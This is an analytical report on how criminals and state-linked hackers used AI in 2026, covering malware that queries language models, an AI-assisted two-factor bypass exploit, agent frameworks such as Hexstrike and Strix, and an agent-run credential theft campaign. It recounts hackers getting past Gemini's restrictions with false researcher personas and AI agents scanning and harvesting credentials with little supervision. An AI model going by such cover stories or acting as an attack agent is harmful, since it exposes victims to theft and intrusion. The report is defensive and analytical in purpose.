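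Later in 2026 another program, CLOSEDQUORUM, went further. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes this Windows malware, which the security group Cisco Talos discovered, as having "fully autonomous command and control". It queries four models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini) and takes the action that the majority select, whereas malware of this type normally waits for orders from a person. The options include stealing passwords, keeping the malware running after a restart, and hiding its code inside another program, according to eSecurity Planet's *CLOSEDQUORUM Malware Lets AI Models Vote on Credential Theft* (2026).

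Here the models choose between attacks, a decision that PROMPTSPY's author never gave to Gemini. But they choose from a limited set, as TIC's en la Web's *CLOSEDQUORUM* (2026), a post on a Spanish technology blog, points out. "Fully autonomous" is therefore a fair description of how the malware gets its orders, but too strong for the attack as a whole. Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed the malware's use in a real attack, so it may have no victims yet.

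### Cutting off the model

A company that cancels an API key can disable part of an attack on every infected computer at once. PROMPTFLUX was especially vulnerable to this because its key was written into the program, and the hourly variant would have copied the same key into every new version. Google disabled the accounts and projects behind PROMPTFLUX. The malware's prompts could also have exposed its author, because their purpose was written in them.

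PROMPTSPY's developers were better prepared. ESET found that the attackers can send a new Gemini key to an infected phone through their control server. Google reported that they can also replace the server used for remote control, and took this as a sign that the developers expected defenders to block parts of the system. Cancelling one key therefore only helps until the attackers get another, but defenders who also block the control server can stop the new key from reaching the phone.

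PROMPTSPY always calls the same version of Gemini, which ESET found was fixed in the program. If Google retired that version, the locking function would fail even if the attackers sent a new key. PROMPTFLUX had avoided this problem by requesting the latest stable release of a Gemini model.

Other attackers use access that belongs to somebody else. Google thought APT28 had probably stolen the keys that PROMPTSTEAL used to call Qwen. Cancelling a stolen key also cuts off its owner, and the hackers may have others. QUIETVAULT, malware that GTIG had seen in real operations by November 2025, steals login tokens from software developers. It also searches for more secrets using AI tools already installed on the victim's computer, so it doesn't need its own key. Techzine reports that DUSTMAKER, a later program, similarly gets a developer's own AI assistant to run malicious scripts.

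CLOSEDQUORUM uses four models from several companies. It can keep working if one becomes unavailable, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026). All the companies would have to act to cut it off completely. An attacker could also run an open-weight model on a private server, where no outside company could cancel the key. The malware would still have to reach that server over the internet, though, and defenders could block the server like any other control server.

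## May: a zero-day exploit built with AI

The main case in the May report was a zero-day exploit, which is attack code for a flaw unknown to the software's maker. GTIG's analysts concluded from the code's style and content that AI had helped make it. The case was harder to interpret than malware that calls a language model, where analysts can find the prompt in the program, because the finished exploit called no model. Google said this was the first time it had identified hackers with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop.

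### What GTIG found

According to Google, well-known criminal hackers had worked together to plan an attack on many systems. GTIG examined the exploits connected with this plan and found a Python script that bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems through a web browser. Two-factor authentication asks for a second proof of identity after the password, such as a code from a phone.

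GTIG reported the flaw to the tool's maker, which has since fixed it. Google also informed law enforcement and saw no evidence of a link to a hostile government, as O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *‘It’s here’: Google issues dire warning after catching hackers using AI*. Google did not name the tool, the hackers or the AI model, so outsiders cannot look up the flaw or test the script themselves. It also would not explain how it found the exploit, according to CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it*.

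The script bypassed two-factor authentication, but only for someone who already had a valid username and password. The hackers would have had to steal, buy or guess login details for every system they wanted to enter. That made the script less dangerous than an exploit that needs no password, but it was still a threat, because criminals trade stolen passwords in bulk and organisations use two-factor authentication largely to make those passwords useless.

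Google wrote that its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use. This caution is sensible because a fix only protects people who install it, and the hackers could have quietly tried the script before GTIG found it. Some of the press dropped the caution, including The Next Web, which reported that the discovery had prevented the attack.

Google was inconsistent about whether the exploit had been used. It wrote that it had identified a threat actor "using" the exploit, and in the next sentence that the actor "planned to use it". In Google's review of zero-days in 2025, GTIG counted a flaw as a zero-day only if someone had maliciously exploited it before a fix was public. The May flaw would meet that definition only if the hackers had already attacked someone with it; otherwise, it was a zero-day only in the looser, more common sense.

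### A wrong assumption about trust

Google described the flaw as a logic error. The developer had "hardcoded a trust assumption", meaning the program always trusted something it should have checked. Google gave few other details.

Suppose a guard at an office's front desk checks each employee's badge, then phones their department to confirm that they are expected. The guard's instructions let anyone who comes up in the car park lift skip the phone call, because only senior managers park there. Later the company opens the car park to visitors but doesn't change the instructions. A thief with a stolen badge can now take the lift and walk in, even though the badge reader and phone work and the guard is following the instructions correctly.

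Most automated tools for finding flaws would miss this one. A fuzzer feeds a program lots of strange input and watches for crashes. In the office, that would be like trying thousands of bent and blank badges, which the badge reader would correctly reject. Static analysis tools scan code, without running it, for patterns that programmers know are dangerous, such as unchecked text from a stranger reaching a database, but the lift exception matches none of these patterns.

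Someone who read the instructions with their purpose in mind might notice that the exception defeats it, because the phone call is meant for everyone. Google says language models are increasingly able to read code this way, working out what the developer intended and spotting where the program contradicts it. But Google also says they still struggle with the complicated access rules in large companies' software.

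A hacker might not need a specialized security model for this. A month before the May report, deSouza (2026), who runs Google Cloud's security business, wrote in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* that general-purpose models can excel at finding flaws.

### Signs that AI wrote the script

The script contained many docstrings, explanatory notes that Python programmers put inside their code, and these read like teaching material. Language models often write such notes because their training data includes many tutorials. A criminal has less need for them, but several hackers were working together, and someone who writes a tool for partners might well explain how it works.

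The severity score in the notes is harder to explain without AI. Security researchers rate flaws from 0 to 10 on a standard scale called CVSS and normally publish the score once a flaw is known. Nobody had published a score for this flaw, so Google concluded that a model had invented the one in the notes. A model that imitates public descriptions of flaws could easily add a score because those descriptions usually include one. A person could also calculate a score, but would gain nothing by putting it in an attack script.

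The formatting is weaker evidence. Google mentioned "textbook" Python, detailed help menus and a tidy block of code for coloured text, but many human programmers write this way or copy such code from templates.

Together, these signs make it very likely that AI wrote at least much of the script. That would be unsurprising, since by the spring of 2026 many programmers were asking models for scripts like this.

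Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, reviewed Google's findings before publication and called the clues "the closest thing yet to a fingerprint at the crime scene" in The New York Times' *Google Says Criminal Hackers Used A.I. to Find a Major Software Flaw* (2026). GTIG's Hultquist told the newspaper that Google had other evidence of AI authorship but declined to discuss it. Google may therefore have a stronger case than it has published, but outsiders can't assess the unpublished evidence.

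flyingpenguin's *Mark of the Prompt*, a post on Davi Ottenheimer's security blog, is more sceptical. It argues that the clues show only that someone formatted the output cleanly, and compares AI to a typewriter, which makes a manuscript neater without writing it. This is a fair point about the help menus, but it doesn't explain the invented score. The comparison works better as an objection to Google's claim that AI also helped find the flaw.

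Clues of this kind may not last, because hackers can delete them. Ryan Hurst, who has worked on security software since the 1990s, argues in *The First AI-Built Zero-Day Is Not the Interesting Part*, on his blog Unmitigated Risk, that the hackers failed by releasing an exploit that "still looked like a tutorial". He also notes that the makers of CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM used a model's wordy code as camouflage. He expects methods that look for AI style to miss more and more cases.

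Hultquist said in Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) that for every zero-day Google can trace to AI, "there are probably many more out there". This is plausible, but it is a guess about cases that nobody has found, and Google published no estimate to support it.

### Whether AI also found the flaw

Google had "high confidence" that the hackers used a model to support both the "discovery and weaponization" of the flaw. The script is good evidence that a model helped with weaponization, which means turning a flaw into a working attack, but poor evidence that one helped find the flaw. A hacker who found the flaw by reading the code and then asked a model to write the exploit could have ended up with the same script, including the invented score.

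Google also pointed out that models are good at noticing this type of flaw. That makes it plausible that AI found this one, but people find such flaws too. flyingpenguin calls them routine in any review of login code, and argues that if automated scanners miss them, humans must have been finding them all along. The tool was open source, so anyone could read its code.

Accounts differ on what GTIG believed. CyberScoop reported that GTIG was fairly confident the hackers had used AI in a meaningful way throughout, but had "yet to determine" whether AI had found the flaw. O'Brien reported that Google had evidence that AI had found it. Larsen, writing as a member of GTIG, said only that the hackers had developed the exploit "with the assistance of AI".

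Google's main sentence exists in two versions. The New York Times and Pan (2026), in *Google: Criminal hackers used AI to find, weaponize software flaw*, both quoted it as high confidence that the hackers "likely leveraged" a model. The word "likely" does not appear in the report on Google's website. Google may have removed it after publication, or journalists may have worked from an earlier draft. Removing the word made the claim firmer, though the edit may have been meant only to fix an awkward phrase.

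The hackers' prompts could settle the question, but Google is unlikely to have them, because it did not believe the hackers had used Gemini. According to CyberScoop, Google was also confident that they had not used Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model that only selected organisations could use at the time.

The published evidence that AI wrote the exploit is therefore much stronger than the evidence that AI found the error. Hurst accepts both claims, and considers finding the error the part that the model did well. He may be right, but his only evidence is Google's account. Some news outlets also overstated the evidence. Notebookcheck wrote that Google had "confirmed" the first known case of an AI-developed zero-day, and The Next Web stated as fact that the model had found the error. Axios was more careful, writing that the model "appeared to identify" it.

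### State-backed hackers search for flaws

GTIG had the finished exploit from the criminal case but had not published any prompts. Google also described how state-backed groups used AI to look for flaws, but did not report that any of them had found a new one.

UNC2814, which SiliconANGLE (2026) describes as allegedly linked to China, told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor or an expert on embedded devices, the small computers inside products such as routers. The group was studying the built-in software of TP-Link routers and programs that use OFTP, a system for exchanging files between companies. In the prompt that Google published, the user was looking for flaws that would let someone run code on a device without logging in. Such a flaw would be more useful to an attacker than the one the criminals' script exploited, which required a password.

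Google called this prompt a simple form of jailbreaking because the hackers used a false story to get past Gemini's restrictions. flyingpenguin objects that researchers routinely examine TP-Link routers and that the user may really have been a security expert. Google also didn't show that Gemini would have refused the same question without the story. These are good objections to the word "jailbreaking", but they don't undermine the finding that UNC2814 was looking for flaws in routers. That finding depends on GTIG's identification of the user, and Google did not publish its evidence for this.

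The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check proof-of-concept exploits (code that demonstrates a flaw). Google said this gave the group a larger collection of working exploits than it could practically have managed without AI. Google did not say how many there were or whether APT45 had attacked anyone with them.

Hurst explains why such repetition can work even if the model is often wrong. Suppose only one answer in 50 contains a working exploit. A group that sends 5,000 prompts would get about 100 working exploits, and could find them by automatically running each answer against a test system. The model doesn't have to be reliable as long as prompts and tests are cheap. But APT45 was working on flaws that were already public, so its repeated prompting is not evidence that it could find zero-days.

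Other hackers tried to improve the model's judgement by giving it examples. They experimented with a plug-in for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that contains a condensed collection of more than 85,000 real flaws. WooYun, a Chinese platform where researchers reported flaws, collected them between 2010 and 2016. The plug-in shows the model relevant examples while it works, without retraining it, so that it checks for mistakes it might otherwise overlook. The cases are old, but programmers still make the same kinds of logic errors.

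Google called this a more sophisticated approach, but did not say which group tried it or whether it worked. As flyingpenguin points out, defenders build tools the same way, so using such a collection doesn't indicate hostile intent.

Google also saw hackers experimenting with the agent tools OpenClaw and OneClaw on deliberately vulnerable practice systems. It took this as a sign that they wanted to make AI-generated attack code more reliable before using it. A suspected Chinese group had already used two other agent tools, Hexstrike and Strix, against real targets.

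### Defenders use the same ability

Google was using AI to find flaws well before the May case. Google DeepMind and Project Zero, the company's team of flaw hunters, built an agent called Big Sleep, which had found its first real flaw by November 2024. ITPro's *Google’s Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability* describes the flaw as a memory-safety error. In such an error, a program reads or changes memory that it should leave alone. Fuzzers look for such errors, so the find did not show that Big Sleep could spot a mistaken assumption about trust.

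In 2025 Google's AI agent Big Sleep used intelligence from GTIG to find a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Google's *A summer of security* says that only hackers had known about the flaw. Google said the hackers had been about to use it, and believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly stopped such an attack. AI's role is less in doubt here than in the May case because Google ran the agent itself. Big Sleep also found 20 flaws in open-source software such as FFmpeg and ImageMagick, which process video and images, according to Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source*.

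Google said in July that its Chrome security team had built software early in 2026 that directs Gemini to search the browser's code for flaws. Google then fixed 1,072 security bugs in two releases, Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 releases combined. SecurityWeek reported that the year's total had passed 1,800 by late July and that Google attributed the surge to AI. One flaw, which had been in the browser for 13 years, could let an attacker escape the sandbox, the barrier that keeps a malicious web page away from the rest of the computer.

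Chrome's November release fixed another 204 flaws. Six were critical, and AI helped find two of those, according to *Chrome patches six critical flaws, two found with AI's help* (Arntz, 2026).

Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find. For Chrome, AI drafts possible fixes, reviews them and writes tests, and engineers then check the changes, according to Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026). Google offers similar help to other companies through CodeMender, an agent that finds and fixes flaws. Google DeepMind introduced it as a research project in October 2025, and it contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects under human supervision. Google released a preview for its cloud customers in July 2026, according to Poireault's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* (2026).

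The new version of CodeMender builds an exploit and runs it in an isolated test environment to check whether a flaw is dangerous. It then drafts a fix for a developer to review. Criminals would also want such an agent, so Google restricts a model tuned for this work to governments and trusted partners. Google took a similar approach in October with Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, a test of security skills. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*, reports that vetted defenders got access first.

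Fixing flaws still takes much longer than finding them. In Constellation Research's *Google Cloud launches AI cybersecurity agent CodeMender*, a Google product lead says that finding a flaw now takes minutes to days, while developing, testing and approving a fix can take 20 to 70 days. These figures help Google sell CodeMender, but other evidence also points to a backlog. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, the programme that gave selected organisations access to Mythos. Only 126 had appeared in the public catalogue of flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*.

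A fix can also help attackers because it shows them where the flaw was. Chrome's developers publish fixes in the browser's open source code before all users have installed them, and Google is trying to shorten that gap. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that hackers had automated this kind of attack by November.

So far, hackers do not seem to prefer the flaws that AI helps find. The security company VulnCheck counted 1,061 publicly disclosed flaws whose finders credited AI. By the middle of 2026, hackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, roughly the same rate as for all flaws. The count excludes any flaws that criminals have found with AI and kept to themselves.

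Google Threat Intelligence Group's (GTIG) *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, published on 30 September 2026, gives more reason for concern. Half of the flaws that GTIG considered likely AI finds would let an attacker run code remotely on someone else's computer, compared with 26% of other flaws, according to Mascellino's summary, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). Google thinks the difference is largely due to researchers pointing their agents at critical systems, so it doesn't necessarily mean that AI is better at finding serious flaws.

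The same study found that public disclosures of flaws doubled from 5,045 in January to 10,477 in July. Hackers exploited an average of 18 flaws a month in 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025. Zero-days rose only from eight to 11 a month, although there were 22 in August. GTIG suggested that most of the growth came from hackers quickly exploiting flaws already public, possibly with AI's help.

Google called confirmed attacks on AI-found flaws an early indicator rather than an established trend. Its example was a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software that Hacktron AI had discovered autonomously. One group of hackers exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more followed within seven days. These hackers learned of the flaw from the disclosure, so they did not need AI to find it.

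## Espionage groups try out agent tools

The February, May and September reports each describe China-linked espionage groups using agent tools to look for weaknesses in other people's systems. These cases are the closest the series comes to a like-for-like comparison. Comparing countries is harder. In February, Hultquist told The Record that North Korea and Iran had adopted AI early to improve their deceptions, while Chinese groups were developing a variety of uses for agents.

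Most of the tools come from penetration testing, in which an organisation asks someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. Spies do much the same work as testers, up to the point where they steal the data.

### A cover story and a code auditor

In late 2025, someone from APT31 told Gemini that they were a security researcher trying out Hexstrike, a public program that lets a language model operate security tools. The group had Gemini act as a cybersecurity expert, analyse flaws and draw up test plans for specific targets in the United States. The work covered ways to run code on someone else's machine, ways past the filters that protect websites, and the results of SQL injection tests, in which a tester enters database commands on a website to see whether the site passes them to its database.

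Suppose a tester tries 300 inputs on a website and three of them produce a database error. Gemini could pick out those three, explain what the errors suggest about the database and propose the next tests, as an experienced hacker could. Google acknowledged that this activity blurs the line between a routine security assessment and preparation for an attack. It acknowledged a similar ambiguity in UNC2970's questions about jobs.

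It isn't clear how far APT31 got with Hexstrike. Google wrote that the group "fabricated a scenario, in one case trialing Hexstrike MCP tooling", so the trial may have been real or just part of the cover story. If the test results were genuine, somebody had already probed the American targets, but Google didn't say who or with which tools, and it reported no break-in.

UNC795, another group based in China, used Gemini several days a week to fix code, do research and develop capabilities for its intrusions. It also used Gemini to work on an AI code auditor, a tool that reads a program's source code and points out flaws. Google thought this "likely" showed an interest in agents. That reading is cautious, and the evidence is thin because a code auditor doesn't have to be an agent. It could just send each file to a model and print the answers.

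Google said UNC795's activity triggered safety systems and that Gemini did not comply with the group's attempts to create capabilities that broke its rules, but it gave no examples. The group kept coming back, so Gemini presumably still answered other questions. Google also wrote that the coding activity described in this part of its report triggered Gemini's "safety responses", but did not say which of APT31's requests, if any, Gemini refused.

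### Hexstrike, Graphiti and Strix against real targets

By May, Google had analysed a case in which a suspected China-linked group used Hexstrike against two targets it did not name, a Japanese technology firm and a prominent East Asian cybersecurity platform. The group combined Hexstrike with a memory system called Graphiti, and also used Strix, a set of agents that look for flaws and check them.

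A language model produces only text, so it needs other software to carry out a scan. Hexstrike (formally HexStrike AI) lets models such as Claude and GPT run more than 150 security programs, according to its README. It connects to the models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to other software. The model names a program and its settings, Hexstrike runs it, and the model reads the output before choosing what to do next.

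Google named two of the programs in this case, subfinder and httpx. Subfinder lists web addresses that belong to an organisation, including ones it may have forgotten, and httpx checks which addresses respond. Testers have long used such programs together, and a simple script can run one after the other. An agent can also change the order, for example by going back to subfinder when httpx finds a server that points to another part of the organisation.

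Graphiti stores the findings, since scans of a large company can easily produce more text than a model can take in at once. It keeps them as a graph, a network of things such as servers and programs with the relationships between them. *ElephantBroker* (2026), a paper on a rival memory system, describes three layers in Graphiti: the raw records, the facts extracted from them, and summaries of related facts.

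Graphiti also records when each fact became true and when it stopped being true, as *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) explains. A fact is current if its start time has passed and its end time has not. These times matter in an attack because companies keep changing their systems.

For example, an agent might find on Monday that three servers run an old version of a program with a known flaw. On Thursday it finds that the company has updated one of them. Graphiti can mark the old fact about that server as no longer current and add the new one. When the agent resumes work on Friday, it looks up the servers, skips the updated one and checks the other two. The model can choose this step itself only because the earlier findings are still available. Otherwise, a person would have to keep the notes and tell the model what to try next.

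Memory can also preserve mistakes. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026) warns that if someone tampers with an agent's memory, the agent may keep reasoning incorrectly and repeat unsafe actions. An ordinary error could have a similar effect. If the model misreads a version number and stores it, later sessions start from the wrong number. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* reports that many errors in HippoRAG, another graph memory, now come from extracting facts rather than searching for them.

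According to its README, Strix uses agents that run an application, look for weaknesses and confirm them with working demonstrations. This spares developers the many false alarms that come from tools that only read code. On somebody else's system, though, a demonstration can itself be an attack. For example, an agent may have to get past a login page to prove that it lets strangers in.

Google said the group used Strix to automate finding and validating flaws, but it did not report that Strix confirmed any flaw or that the group broke into either organisation. The published case therefore supports Google's claim that the model had become "an active participant in the offensive chain" only for the search for weaknesses, because it contains nothing about later stages. Google also wrote that such frameworks could work "with minimal human oversight", but did not say how much the group supervised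 Strix.

### The framework that stayed unfinished

The September report describes a China-linked espionage group that wanted to build its own tool. According to Mitchell, the group used Gemini to design a penetration testing framework that would observe a target, reason about what to do and carry out the first tasks itself. These tasks included port scanning, which finds the numbered entry points on a computer that accept connections, and service parsing, which uses the replies to identify the software running there.

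The framework was designed to run in a loop. If a scan showed an open entry point, the framework would identify the program behind it, and the model would use that information to choose the next scan. Hexstrike already offered something very similar, and none of the published accounts explains why the group wanted a separate tool. It may have wanted one that defenders would not recognise, or one that suited its methods.

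SiliconANGLE reported that the group got no further than trying to build the framework. Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved. The group may have found the task too hard, lost access before it could finish, or carried on with another company's model.

Mitchell reports that a second China-linked group was experimenting with AI development tools to build an automated pipeline for breaking into systems and for the work that follows a break-in. The group asked several models to write exploit scripts, create phishing messages and fix errors. Using several models means each AI company sees only some of the prompts.

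News outlets differed on how much GTIG ruled out in September. SiliconANGLE reported that it ruled out all fully autonomous attack pipelines, while CyberInsider reported only that GTIG had not seen hackers run pipelines that both discover and exploit zero-days without human help. CyberInsider's version does not exclude automated attacks on flaws that are already public. SiliconANGLE's version was out of date by 16 November, when Google described what Otto calls the first fully automated AI cyberattack.

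### From asking to deploying

Google's February report described a group asking Gemini for help with a tool, and its May report described a group using that tool against real organisations. The trend did not continue in September, when the group with the new framework had not finished it. In all three reports, the hackers wanted AI mainly to find weaknesses, and Google reported no successful break-in by any of these groups using an agent tool.

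The cases also involve different groups, so they don't show one group making progress. Google named APT31 and UNC795 in February, but said only that the May group had suspected links to China. APT31 may have used Hexstrike in earnest before the May group did, or may never have used it at all.

The reports also differ in their evidence. Those from February and September described what people asked Gemini, while the May report described tools that a group had deployed, without saying which model controlled them or how GTIG had learned of the case. If APT31 had connected Hexstrike to another company's model in 2025, Google might have seen only the questions the group asked Gemini. Some activity may also be moving out of Google's view. GTIG suspects that UNC6508, a China-linked group, runs open-weight models inside its victims' cloud systems.

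Evidence from outside Google's reports shows that Chinese hackers were using AI in successful break-ins by the summer. In June the security company Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong that held victims' source code, attack scripts and the operators' logs, according to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026). The hackers had taken employee data from a Thai government system and breached an Afghan government website for citizens' complaints. They used Claude Code and the Chinese model DeepSeek to think through ways to get past defences, rework exploits and create phishing pages.

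SC Media calls these attacks automated, but in most of the tasks it lists, AI was helping human hackers. The case is good evidence that AI contributed to espionage, but weaker evidence that agents chose the steps. It also shows why the absence of a break-in from Google's three reports is a poor guide to what Chinese groups could do.

Espionage groups also have a reason not to hand more work to agents. Hultquist told CyberScoop in *Google finds state-sponsored hackers use AI at ‘all stages’ of attack cycle* that they may not want agents' speed and scale if these make an operation easier to detect. An agent that tries hundreds of addresses leaves hundreds of entries in the target's logs. This may matter less to a criminal who needs one afternoon inside a network than to a spy who hopes to stay for years. Hultquist expected AI to help small criminal groups more than state-backed hackers on average.

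Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, drew a similar contrast in August. It described an earlier Chinese experiment in letting Claude do the hacking, which Anthropic exposed in 2025, as error-prone and noisy but sometimes successful. It compared this with SilkParasite, a group that spies on governments in Central Asia and that the security company Bitdefender linked to China with medium confidence. SilkParasite was using AI in a supporting role. A group that limits what its agents can do on their own may therefore be acting out of caution, rather than because it is behind other groups.

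### Why public testing tools help attackers

A group that downloads Hexstrike or Strix saves its own programmers a lot of time, because somebody has already connected the security programs, written instructions for the agents and worked out how to pass results between them. The attacker still has to choose a target and supply a model, but models are easy to find. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models matched the leading ones within four to eight months, CyberScoop reported.

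These tools also give attackers cover. Nine months after its creation, Hexstrike had nearly 8,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, a rough measure of interest, according to SourcePulse's *hexstrike-ai*. That interest made APT31's claim to be a researcher trying it out believable. Traces of Hexstrike in a victim's logs would do little to identify who had used it, although defenders can download the program and learn to recognise its activity.

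*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that 60 of the 113 systems it reviewed had capabilities that were offensive or useful to both attackers and defenders. It also describes a test on a real organisation's network in which an agent came second, beating nine of ten human professionals. The agent cost about $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a human tester. The survey concludes that people with much less skill can now attempt operations that used to need experts. The test only partly supports this because experts built the agent, though someone who downloads a finished tool benefits from their expertise.

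*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) makes a serious case for publishing such tools anyway. It argues that human testing is too expensive to do continuously and that many organisations can't get access to the closed commercial alternatives. It also argues that the added risk is minimal because similar tools are already public and new ones are easy to make. The researchers still had someone watch every session of their own tests, ready to stop the agent, but an attacker can skip that precaution.

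The risk a public tool adds depends largely on how easily attackers could build their own. The unfinished framework in the September report is slight evidence that building one can take some effort even for a state-linked group with access to Gemini, though Google may have cut the work short. Withdrawing Hexstrike or Strix now would achieve little, since anyone can keep a copy. Attackers also have other tools. On 30 October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advised organisations on dealing with intrusions by hackers using ARTEX and similar testing frameworks.

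## September: agents run a credential theft campaign

The main case in the 8 September report involves a suspected criminal rather than a spy. Between April and June 2026, someone broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used AI agents there to steal thousands of credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to accounts and services. The credentials belonged to people or companies other than the organisation that was broken into. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* (2026) reports that Google called this "an agent-enabled mass credential harvesting campaign" and said it took less than six hours.

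### What the attacker supplied

SiliconANGLE reports that the attacker broke into the organisation's cloud infrastructure, the computers and storage it rents from a provider, before assembling the agents. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* opens by claiming that agents also carried out the break-in, but later gives the same order of events as SiliconANGLE. The case is therefore not evidence that agents can break into a company's cloud without help.

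Once inside, the attacker combined an AI coding chatbot, a prompt that ITPro describes as simple, and a set of agent instructions. A coding chatbot writes and corrects programs on request, and many can also run them. The instructions were Markdown files, which are plain text with marks for headings and lists. They served as playbooks, the security term for written procedures for particular situations.

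None of the press accounts quotes the playbooks, but they may resemble a call centre handbook. A few pages on the purpose of the calls, the order of the questions and what to do if the line drops can let a new employee handle hundreds of calls without asking the manager about each one. A playbook can similarly give an agent the goal, the order of work and the response to common problems, and its author can reuse it for the next attack.

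The six hours it took to plan, build and run the campaign don't include preparing the playbooks. SiliconANGLE and ITPro both call the playbooks preconfigured, so the attacker had them ready beforehand. Writing and testing them may have taken days or weeks, or the attacker could have got them from somebody else.

Accounts also differ on when the six hours began. ITPro's opening sentence counts the break-in as part of the six hours, while CyberInsider counts only the time spent building and launching the theft operation. If CyberInsider is right, the attacker may have been in the cloud system for much longer than six hours.

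### What the agents did

The agents scanned for vulnerable systems and collected credentials from them. Credentials are often easy to find on a web server because programs need them. An online shop's website, for example, needs a password for its database and a key for the company that handles its card payments. Developers commonly keep these in one settings file called .env, so an attacker who can read that file gets all of them.

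Hackers have scanned the internet with ordinary scripts for decades, and a script can copy a settings file without AI. The agents were more useful than scripts when something went wrong. Suppose a script checks 5,000 websites, and a third of them reply in a format its author didn't expect. The script keeps running and logs about 1,700 failures. The next morning, its author reads the log, fixes the code and starts again. An agent can read the first few errors, fix the code and continue within minutes.

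According to ITPro, the agents did this kind of troubleshooting in real time, without human intervention. They also rotated IP addresses, the numbers that identify computers on the internet. A website may block an address that sends hundreds of suspicious requests, and rotation lets the attacker continue from another. Ordinary scanning tools can do this too. The accounts don't make clear whether the agents used judgement to decide when to switch or ran code that switched at set intervals.

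If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the attacker collected more than five credentials a minute on average, even counting the time spent on planning and building. But that rate is weak evidence of what AI contributed, because a conventional program can copy 20 keys from a file in less than a second. How soon the attacker had a working program is more notable. ITPro compares the scale and speed to those of larger groups with more resources, which could have assigned several programmers to the job.

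The press accounts describe a "multi-agent" framework but don't specify how many agents it used or how they divided the work. One agent may have scanned while another fixed the code, or several may have done the same job on different lists of targets. The term alone doesn't show that the agents coordinated in a complex way.

### Why the traffic looked legitimate

Websites and security products often block IP addresses with a history of attacks, and they may treat traffic from cheap, newly rented servers as suspicious. The attacker avoided both problems by running the scans from the victim's cloud, so they came from a real organisation's addresses.

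Cloud traffic is also hard to block in bulk. For example, if the agents compromised a hospital and then scanned an online shop, the shop's logs would show requests from a large cloud provider, which may also host the shop's payment company, delivery service and many of its business customers. Blocking the provider would cut the shop off from all of them, and tracing the requests would lead to the hospital rather than the attacker.

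This approach also meant the attacker didn't have to set up servers, as eSecurity Planet notes. But the activity could still stand out in one place, the first victim's own account, because an account that normally runs a website has no reason to contact thousands of strangers in an afternoon. CyberInsider advises organisations to watch for unusual use of computing power and APIs, and an owner who did so might have noticed. Somebody evidently did at some point, because Mandiant investigated, but it is unclear from published reports whether that was during the campaign or weeks later.

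### What is not public

None of the press accounts names the chatbot or the model behind it, so it is hard to say who could have stopped the campaign. The developer of a commercial service would have had the prompts and might have recognised them as malicious, but no developer would have been monitoring them if the attacker ran an open-weight model. Mitchell reports that Google disrupted several of the campaigns in the report by disabling accounts and other assets, but does not say whether this was one of them.

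The accounts also don't explain how the attacker first got into the cloud system, or how many organisations lost credentials. The number of credentials is a poor guide to the number of victims. If each organisation lost 20, 3,000 credentials would come from only 150 organisations. Some of the credentials may have been out of date, and nobody has reported what the attacker did with those that worked.

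It is unclear how the agents stole the credentials. Google wrote of "harvesting", which could include reading settings files that owners had carelessly left public. Hultquist called the operation "a mass exploitation campaign", which suggests that the agents broke into other systems through software flaws. This is plausible because the agents scanned for vulnerabilities, but none of the accounts identifies a flaw they used.

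Despite these gaps, this case is stronger evidence than most earlier cases of agent use. APT31's questions about Hexstrike showed an interest in agents, and the suspected Chinese group in May used agents to look for weaknesses. Here, Mandiant investigated a successful attack in which agents had done much of the work.

### The Recon server

GTIG separately discovered a command-and-control server, a machine from which a hacker directs an operation. Its operator had left it open to the internet, and it ran a platform called Recon. Google did not link the server to the six-hour campaign.

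CyberInsider lists some of the files. They included AGENTS.md, a name many coding tools use for standing instructions that an agent reads before starting work, and KNOWLEDGE.md, which presumably held background information for the agents. A third file's name referred to agentic vulnerability research. There was also a memory folder, which probably let an agent use findings from earlier sessions, as Graphiti did for the group in May.

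Another folder belonged to OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that runs on the user's own computer and carries out tasks the user sends through a messaging app, for example from a phone. OpenClaw appeared in November 2025 and quickly became very popular, so finding it on a server does little to identify the owner.

These files show that someone had prepared the server for agents. They are weaker evidence of what the agents did, because a programmer could use the same kinds of files to have an agent build a website. The file on vulnerability research makes it more likely that the agents helped with attacks, but only its contents or the server's logs could show how much they did on their own.

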